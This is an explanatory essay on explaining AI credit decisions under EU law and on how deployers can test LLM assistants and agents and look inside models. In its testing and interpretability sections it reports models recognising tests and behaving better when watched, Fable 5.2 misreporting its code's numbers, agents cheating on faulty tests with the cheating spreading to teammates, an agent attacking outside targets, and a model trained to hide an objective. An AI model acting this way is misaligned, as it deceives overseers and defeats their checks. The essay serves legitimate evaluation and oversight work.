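Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The decision does not have to be fully automated. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. For a credit decision, it is unclear whether the "main elements" include the factors behind the model's grade or only the bank's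 reasons for acting on it.

Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. But the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays the high-risk rules for systems such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. A lender can argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before that date, so Article 86 doesn't yet cover any of them. Applicants should plan on the later date and use the GDPR until then.

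### Two explanations of one refusal

To see how a lender might find its reasons, suppose for now that the bank uses a conventional machine-learning model that gives every applicant a score out of 100 and approves those with at least 60. A typical approved applicant spends 20% of their income on debt payments, has traded for six years and has missed no payments. They score 80. The electrician spends 45%, has traded for one year and has missed one payment. She scores 54. The bank can run the model on any mixture of these facts:

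| Debt payments | Years trading | Score with no missed payment | Score with one missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 80 | 74 |
| 45% | 6 | 72 | 66 |
| 20% | 1 | 76 | 70 |
| 45% | 1 | 60 | 54 |

Feature attribution divides the 26 points between her and the typical applicant among the three facts. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The calculation goes as follows:

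1. Start with the typical applicant and replace their facts with the electrician's one at a time, noting how much each replacement lowers the score.
2. Repeat this in every possible order. The order matters because the model penalises heavy debt more in a young business. Her debt costs 8 points if it comes before her trading history (80 to 72) and 16 points if it comes after (76 to 60).
3. Average the results for each fact. Her debt accounts for 12 points, her short trading history for 8 and the missed payment for 6.

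By this method, debt is the main reason. (With 30 facts there would be far too many orders to try, so software samples or approximates them.)

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

1. Set the target, which is 60 points.
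2. Decide how to measure a change. The bank might count one missed payment, one year of trading or five percentage points of debt as one step each.
3. Find the fewest steps that reach the target. Removing the missed payment takes one step and brings her to exactly 60. If the score changes evenly between the values in the table, reducing her debt would take two steps and a longer trading history three.

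By this method, the missed payment is the main reason, although attribution ranked it last. Both calculations are correct. Attribution explains why she scored so far below a typical applicant, while the counterfactual identifies what would have got her approved. The American phrase "principal reasons" seems closer to attribution, and the Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is closer to a counterfactual.

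Each method also depends on choices that the applicant never sees. If the bank measured every change as a share of the gap between her and the typical applicant, the counterfactual would point to debt as well. Attribution depends on the comparison group. For scoring systems, the CFPB lets a lender compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an ordinary scorecard gives her 15 points for debt and 10 for trading history, while applicants near the pass mark average 18 and 20, and all applicants average 30 and 22. Her largest shortfall is in trading history against the first group and in debt against the second, so the lender could comply by giving either as the main reason.

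The bank can list all the facts behind a decision if there are only three. If there are 200, it has to choose about four, and it could use whichever selection method gives the least embarrassing ones. It should therefore choose the method and the comparison group before it sees any refusals, and record both.

Earlier research suggests that such conflicts were common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. They also compared six attribution methods on several data sets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features were most important. Many practitioners settled conflicts by using the method they preferred. A study of credit models from around the same time, by the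 non-profit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, was more encouraging. It found that some tools reliably identified what drove a complex model's decisions, though no single tool was best at everything. These studies tested models far smaller than a frontier model.

### When a language model decides

When a frontier model reads the electrician's application, there is no fixed list of facts to divide the points among. The model reads her bank statements, her business plan and perhaps a covering letter, and anything in them, including her spelling, could affect the grade.

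A model's stated reasons, like its visible reasoning, may not be what caused its answer. Matton and colleagues tested this in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) by changing individual facts in questions and comparing the effects on models' answers with the models' explanations. Some explanations hid the influence of social stereotypes, and some, on medical questions, were misleading about which evidence had mattered. A bank that asks a model for its reasons and pastes its fluent paragraph about an applicant's debts into a notice may be giving reasons that are specific and wrong.

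The bank can get better evidence from sensitivity analysis, which here means rerunning her application with one fact changed. The bank must use the same model version and instructions, and change the fact everywhere it appears. If the summary no longer shows a missed payment but the bank statement still does, the test measures the effect of the contradiction between the two documents.

One rerun is not enough, because the model's answers vary. Suppose the bank runs the original application 50 times and the model recommends refusal 41 times (82%). In 50 runs without the missed payment, it recommends refusal 17 times (34%). Allowing for chance, the true fall is probably between about 31 and 65 percentage points, so the missed payment clearly matters. If the bank instead keeps the missed payment and lengthens the trading history, the model recommends refusal 38 times (76%). That fall of 6 points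 could easily be chance, and the bank would need about 700 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The bank could afford this for one disputed loan, but doing it for every refusal and every fact could be expensive.

Changing one fact at a time can also miss causes. If heavy debt and a missed payment would each be enough for a refusal, removing only one still leaves a refusal, and the bank might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The bank should also test suspected causes in pairs.

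In nine of the 50 runs, the model did not recommend refusing the electrician, so bad luck was part of the reason she was refused. None of the sample forms lists chance as a reason. Even if the bank graded every application several times and used the most common grade, a borderline applicant's result would still depend partly on chance.

### Letting a simple rule decide

The bank could instead use the language model only to extract the facts, and make the decision with an ordinary scorecard. The model would read the statements and fill in three fields: debt payments as a share of income, years of trading and missed payments. The scorecard would assign points for each field and add them up. The bank would then know exactly which factors it scored and how many points the electrician lost on each, though it would still have to choose a comparison group.

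The language model could still make mistakes, but people could check its entries. If it recorded a missed payment because a transfer arrived a day late over a public holiday, the electrician could spot the error when she read the notice and send proof. Nobody could check a grade of 5 in the same way. The bank could also measure the error rate by having staff fill in the same fields for a few hundred applications and comparing their entries with the model's.

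However, a scorecard ignores any information it has no field for. The electrician may have a signed contract for a year's work on a housing development, which a frontier model might detect and weight appropriately. The bank could add a field for signed contracts, or let a loan officer consider such information and explain how it affected the decision. For data that fit neatly into a table, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, as Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, so the bank may lose little accuracy by using a scorecard.

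The arrangement works only if the fields contain facts. If the bank adds a field called "quality of business plan, from 1 to 5" and lets the language model fill it in, the scorecard will show how many points the electrician lost for her plan, but nobody will know why the model rated it a 2.

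## What a deployer can learn by testing

Rerunning the electrician's application shows what drove one decision. To learn how often a system goes wrong, a deployer has to run many cases, preferably before its customers do. This doesn't require a look inside the model, so even the pharmacy chain can test its assistant. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Read the developer's instructions and its system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), and note every weakness that could affect advice about medicines.
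2. List the harms that matter in this use. A wrong dose for a child belongs on the list, as does a missed interaction between two medicines. The model's skill at hacking, which can take up much of a system card, mostly doesn't.
3. Build test cases from the chain's own traffic. Remove names but keep the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and have a pharmacist write down what would count as a dangerous answer.
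4. Run the cases through the finished assistant, with the instructions and settings that customers will get, and score the answers.
5. Compare the scores with a release threshold that the chain chose before seeing them, such as no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000 answers.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the model or the instructions.

### What a system card can prove

A system card mostly helps the chain decide what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 58.3 on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, but that score is not an error rate and doesn't show how the model handles children's doses. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hardest safety prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

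System cards also change. OpenAI published this one on September 3, 2026 and revised Astra's health scores on September 22, after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. The chain should keep dated copies, because a court may later ask what a reasonable deployer could have known at launch. The chain would struggle to argue that it couldn't have discovered a weakness the developer had reported by then. If the card doesn't mention the weakness, that helps the chain's case much less than a mention would hurt it, since the developer probably never tested a pharmacy's assistant.

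Published test results are often too vague for a deployer to use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful cases and trials. An older model card, for Claude 2, reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. But the developer, Anthropic, had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the answers was bad. That share matters to a deployer because its customers receive individual answers.

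The model that answers a test may not be the one named on the report. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model as a safeguard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated it. A customer's question about a toxic dose could plausibly be passed to the weaker model too, so the chain should log which model produced each answer.

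### Test cases from real conversations

Public benchmarks are a tempting substitute for the chain's own cases, but their prompts look little like customers' questions. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries. On a measure of text similarity, prompts within a benchmark scored about 0.18 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real queries. (The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.)

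OpenAI has measured how much real conversations help predict a new model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the results with what happened after release. Among kinds whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts covered only some of these kinds, and on those they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

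One forecast badly underestimated how often the new model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the test software and the live service. The chain should therefore run its test cases through the same software it will use to serve customers.

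A chain that has never run an assistant has no such traffic, but it can use customer emails and questions typed into its website, or start from public data. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a free public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it worked quite well as a substitute. Their estimates with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

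### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*. If *n* tests are independent, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is why 3,000 clean tests could not rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 in the chain's product liability case. The chain needs about 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Even at that rate, a million uses would produce roughly 100 failures.

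The table gives the chance that a test misses a fault completely.

| Independent tests | Fault in 1 of 100 answers | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

A test of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one case out of 10,000. Testing is still a good way to find more common faults, and a firm that skips it has little excuse for missing them.

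If one of the 30,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 6,300. After fixing that fault, the chain needs new cases for the next run. A clean second run on the same cases proves little, because the chain has now adjusted the assistant to them.

How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur works through a case in which releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. To justify release, testing then has to cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of one in 1,000 and "safe" means half that, this takes 9,204 tests without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 92,097.

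### Why many prompts can count as few tests

All this assumes that the tests are independent. The cheapest way to get 30,000 prompts is to write 1,000 templates and have software produce 30 versions of each by changing names, ages and medicines. But if the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 correctly too, so they add less information than 29 new questions would. Statisticians estimate the loss as follows:

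effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With 30 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 prompts count as about 7,700 independent tests, and the bound weakens from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,600. At a correlation of 1, all the versions of a template count as one test.

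Real correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers by running each of 120 prompts 20 times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to correct the margin of error for such groups, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this by resampling whole groups. Neither helps much with a clean result, because resampling thousands of passes only produces more passes. A clean run also doesn't show how correlated the results within a group are. The chain could estimate that correlation from an earlier version of the assistant that failed some tests, or be cautious and count templates instead of prompts.

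### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

The simplest way to need fewer tests is to test risky questions more heavily. Suppose long messages about several family members make up 2% of the traffic, and the chain suspects that nearly all wrong doses occur there. If 600 independent tests of such messages produce no wrong doses, the failure rate for these messages is probably below one in 200. They would then account for at most one wrong dose per 10,000 answers overall. This takes 600 tests instead of 30,000, but it relies on the chain's belief that the other 98% of questions are safe, so the chain should test some of those too.

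Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a question that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one on the fiftieth attempt. Applied to the pharmacy, their method would work like this:

1. Put each of 1,000 questions to the assistant many times and record how often each gets a wrong dose.
2. Look at the worst questions. Suppose the worst one in 100 fail at least 1% of the time and the worst one in 1,000 fails 10% of the time.
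3. Take the negative logarithm of each rate, which gives 4.6 and 2.3. Jones and colleagues found that this number tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here it halves.
4. Continue the pattern. It gives 1.15 for 10,000 questions and 0.58 for 100,000, which correspond to failure rates of 32% and 56%.

The chain should therefore expect that, among 100,000 customers' questions, one will get a wrong dose more than half the time. Yet if it had asked its 1,000 test questions only once each, it might well have seen no failure at all. (Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten worst questions, not just two points.)

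The main tests of the method used requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which means they understated the risk. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, and a few unusual ones among the ten worst can distort the trend.

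The method can also take more computing than direct testing, since asking 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 answers, compared with the 30,000 direct tests. It is most useful to a firm that has a large computing budget but few realistic questions.

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate from fewer answers than ordinary sampling needs. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then reduces the weight of each failure by how much less probable it is in the original model. If the altered model fails one time in ten and its failures are on average 1,000 times less probable in the original, the original fails about once in 10,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*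 (2026) applies the same principle to failures that might occur once in a billion runs.

A customer with only an interface usually can't use these techniques, because it can't alter the model or see how probable each full answer was. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require altering the model. It concentrates on partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but it needs access to the model's internal activity to recognise them. The techniques are also immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour, and no earlier method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples and training on them. That baseline requires a tester to have found some failures already.

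### Tests that could not have caught the fault

A clean result means little if the test was too weak to reveal the fault. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same test on a system known to have the fault. The chain could create such a system by telling a copy of the assistant to ignore patients' ages. Suppose the test catches such copies nine times in ten and raises a false alarm about a sound assistant one time in ten. A clean result then cuts the odds of a fault to a ninth of what they were. If the false alarm rate were 85%, it would cut the odds by only a third. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so the test is probably somewhat weaker than the control suggests.

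Skilled people who try to provoke bad answers can find faults that a fixed list of questions would miss. But if a pharmacist sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as a single trial.

The scoring can fail as well. Reading 30,000 answers is tedious, so the grader is usually another language model. If it misses one dangerous dose in five, 30,000 clean tests show a rate below one in 8,000, not one in 10,000. Graders also raise false alarms. The first experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, used an automated detector that was right about only 78% of the submissions it flagged. Vaid had other models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, and revised the detector, which was then right more than 99% of the time. The chain's pharmacists could check a grader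 in the same way.

However, checkers can be too trusting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes how several apparent grader errors turned out to be real cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, and its explanations had sounded honest.

### Updates that make old results obsolete

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and includes advice on instructions written for older models. A deployer that moves its old instructions to the new model is using an assistant it has not tested.

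A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to OpenAI's own standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The chain should stay on one model version where the developer allows it, and rerun the same few hundred cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

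For announced updates, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two cautious steps. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers real customers' questions, but only the testers see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version, so a bad fault hurts fewer people. After these steps, monitoring replaces testing.

### Models that recognise a test

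A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and most conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every kind of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also found that frontier models from several developers distinguish tests from real use well above chance.

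Models can also notice during a test that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

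The effect of suspecting a test varies widely between models. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not always make models careful. One model reasoned that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

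Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has only small effects on behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more aware of tests than its predecessors, but that this changed its behaviour only modestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers of open-weight models. Recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A high recognition rate therefore gives a deployer reason to doubt a good result but does not prove it false.

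The chain has an advantage over the developer's safety testers because it can test the assistant with real questions, such as one about fever syrup, which are less likely to look like tests. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rate in normal use. The chain can also copy peralice's experiment by running 500 cases with and without a line announcing a test. If the assistant is noticeably safer with the line, the chain should be less confident in its other test results.

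### Agents, alone and in groups

An agent has more chances to go wrong than an assistant that answers one question. Suppose the bank uses an agent to assemble loan files in 200 steps, and each step is right 99.9% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 18% of the files will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Real agents sometimes notice their mistakes and sometimes build on them, so the bank has to test whole tasks as well as single steps.

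A deployer can't safely test an agent on live systems, where a faulty agent might do the harm the test is meant to prevent, such as sending emails or deleting records. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and examples of past tool replies, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI used a similar simulation to compare Astra with its predecessor on 54,218 internal coding tasks. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for the older model.

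Small changes in an agent's instructions can matter more than a new model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which simulated internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. A bank should therefore test an agent with the exact instructions it will use.

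Testing agents one at a time can miss a problem that appears when they work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the plan for each in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

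When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

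Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the total to 12%. The cheating did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in these networks followed the rule.

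The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a bank. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The problems were also impossible to solve honestly, which invites cheating. But a deployer that had tested each of these agents only on its own would have expected a cheating rate of 7%. If a bank's agents share a workspace and an automatic check rejects files with no income figure, the bank should plant a file in which an agent invented the figure and passed, then see whether other agents start inventing figures too. Vaid also advises marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

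### What each firm could be expected to run

Computing costs are rarely a good excuse for not testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $40 per million it writes. If each test question and its instructions take 1,500 tokens and the answer takes 500, 30,000 tests cost about $960. Having the same model grade the answers might add $840, though long reasoning could multiply both figures. Labor costs more. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per case to write down what would be dangerous, 30,000 cases take 1,000 hours.

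A small firm, such as a single pharmacy, could read the system card and run 300 realistic cases. This would take about $20 in computing and ten hours of a pharmacist's time, and finding no failures would show a failure rate below about 1%. That rate is acceptable for questions about opening hours but not for questions about children's doses, so the pharmacy should have the assistant refer dose questions to a person. It should run the cases again after each update.

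A large bank already has staff who validate models. It could reasonably run tens of thousands of varied cases, include positive controls, and have people check the grader. Agents cost more to test. A long task that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 costs about $10 at the same prices, so 3,000 tasks cost $30,000 and could show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The bank should also test its agents in the groups they will work in.

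**A developer** can test on a larger scale than its customers can. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and answering a million questions as long as the pharmacy's would cost about $32,000 even at customer prices. A test of that size would probably still miss a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations, so the developer should also use methods that need access to the model's internals. It should publish the number of failures, the number of independent trials and how much the results depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. It should also give outside evaluators enough time. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

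## What can be learned from inside a model, and who can look

The pharmacy chain's tests may show that its assistant gets one dose in 5,000 wrong without showing why. The model may lose track of the child in a long message, or it may register the child's age and still produce an adult dose. The two faults need different repairs, and a court may later ask whether the chain chose a sensible one. Interpretability methods can sometimes distinguish them. Most of these methods require the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while it processes a particular message. (The parameters stay the same from one message to the next, but the activations change.)

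### Who gets which access

| Access | What someone can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Run tests and change one fact at a time | Every customer |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Train the model further on new examples and test the result | Customers of some closed models |
| Visible reasoning | Read a summary of the model's working or, with the raw text, edit a step and see whether the answer changes | Customers often get a summary, and a few outside evaluators get the raw text |
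| Activations | Use probes, steering and similar methods | The developer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| All parameters and the training data | Also search the training text for the cause of a fault | The developer, and users of the few models published with their data |

Fine-tuning can change how the assistant handles doses but reveals little about why it went wrong. Developers have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

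An open-weight model gives its user the parameters but rarely the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) names a few exceptions, such as OLMo and Pythia. A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may also get only text. To study the model's activations, it would then have to run the model itself or persuade the host to record them.

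### Looking for a known fact with a probe

Suppose the chain runs an open-weight model and has kept the version that answered the father. It could check whether the child's age was still present inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations:

1. Write 400 messages that each mention an adult and a child. Half ask for the child's dose and half for the adult's.
2. Run each message and record the activations just before the answer begins, which might be a list of 8,000 numbers.
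3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high when the patient is a child and low when the patient is an adult.
4. Try the probe on 100 new messages that someone else wrote. Then shuffle the labels on the original 400, train it again, and check that it now does no better than guessing.
5. Run the original probe on the father's message.

The fourth step is essential because, with 8,000 weights and only 400 messages, a probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

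A high score on the father's message would support the claim that the model still represented the patient as a child when it began to answer. The family's expert could refute this by showing that the probe responds to the word "syrup" and gives the same score when the syrup is for a grandfather. Even a sound probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it. It also doesn't show that the chain knew anything that evening, because nobody was reading the activations, though the chain does know once its engineers have run the probe and seen the result.

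### Listing a model's concepts

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list a model's concepts without deciding in advance what they are. A researcher records activations from a great deal of text and trains a second network to rebuild each one from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …, where almost every *a* is zero

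The researcher then reads the passages in which each entry was most active and labels it. In 2024, Anthropic found an entry in one of its models that was active when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. An investigator at the chain could look up which entries were active when the assistant answered the father, and might find one for adult medicines but none for children.

Such a result could support the claim that a concept was active in a particular answer, but it is much weaker evidence that a concept was absent. If a lender tells a supervisor that it searched the dictionary and that the model does not represent applicants' ethnicity, the supervisor can refute this by training a probe that predicts ethnicity from the same activations.

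Dictionaries lose information in practice. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect users' harmful intent from activations. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. A probe limited to one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 entries could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

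They did better in an exercise that Anthropic published the same month, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on an invented academic study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find the hidden objective. The three with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, some of them with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, which had roughly the access of an ordinary customer, failed. A deployer accused of not looking hard enough could reasonably cite that failure, though it doesn't prove that a customer could never find such a fault.

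In a later version of the exercise, AI agents did the searching. They succeeded with a dictionary that researchers had built from data including the invented study, and failed with one built from other data. The dictionary may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for the incriminating documents. This seriously limits its use to deployers, who seldom have a model's training data and don't know what data to use instead.

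### Tracing the steps to an answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation from a question to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in effect, for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

1. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of dictionary entries.
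2. They put the question to this substitute and recorded which entries were active.
3. They calculated how much each entry contributed to later ones and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections. The remaining diagram led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.
4. They went back to the original model and swapped the activity for Texas with activity for California. The answer changed to Sacramento.

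A result like this could support a claim that a particular intermediate step led to a particular answer. But the diagram describes only the substitute model, so the claim fails if making the same swap in the original model leaves its answer unchanged.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even successful diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take an expert hours. The researchers could also choose their prompts, while a court has to deal with the father's long message. The method's chance of explaining a disputed answer was therefore probably well below one in four.

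Circuit diagrams have become one check among several, and Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts most of its effort into a complete account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift towards safety work that should produce results within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that isn't visible in a model's text and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by its leader, Neel Nanda, recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical safety tasks.

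### Turning activations into sentences

The most promising successor produces descriptions that anyone can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy writes a paragraph about an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards a close match, which favors paragraphs that capture more of the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

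When AI agents searched again for the planted objective, those with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed without the training data. However, the output from a version that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not why the model acted on them.

The tool also helped to find a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt was in English but the reply was still in the original language. A court would find that sort of evidence useful because an expert for the other side could inspect the same file, but only the developer had it.

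The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. An investigator should therefore use a description to decide what to check. If the description attributes the wrong dose to a mention of the father's blood pressure tablets, the chain can remove that mention and run the edited message many times. If the wrong dose appears just as often, the explanation is wrong.

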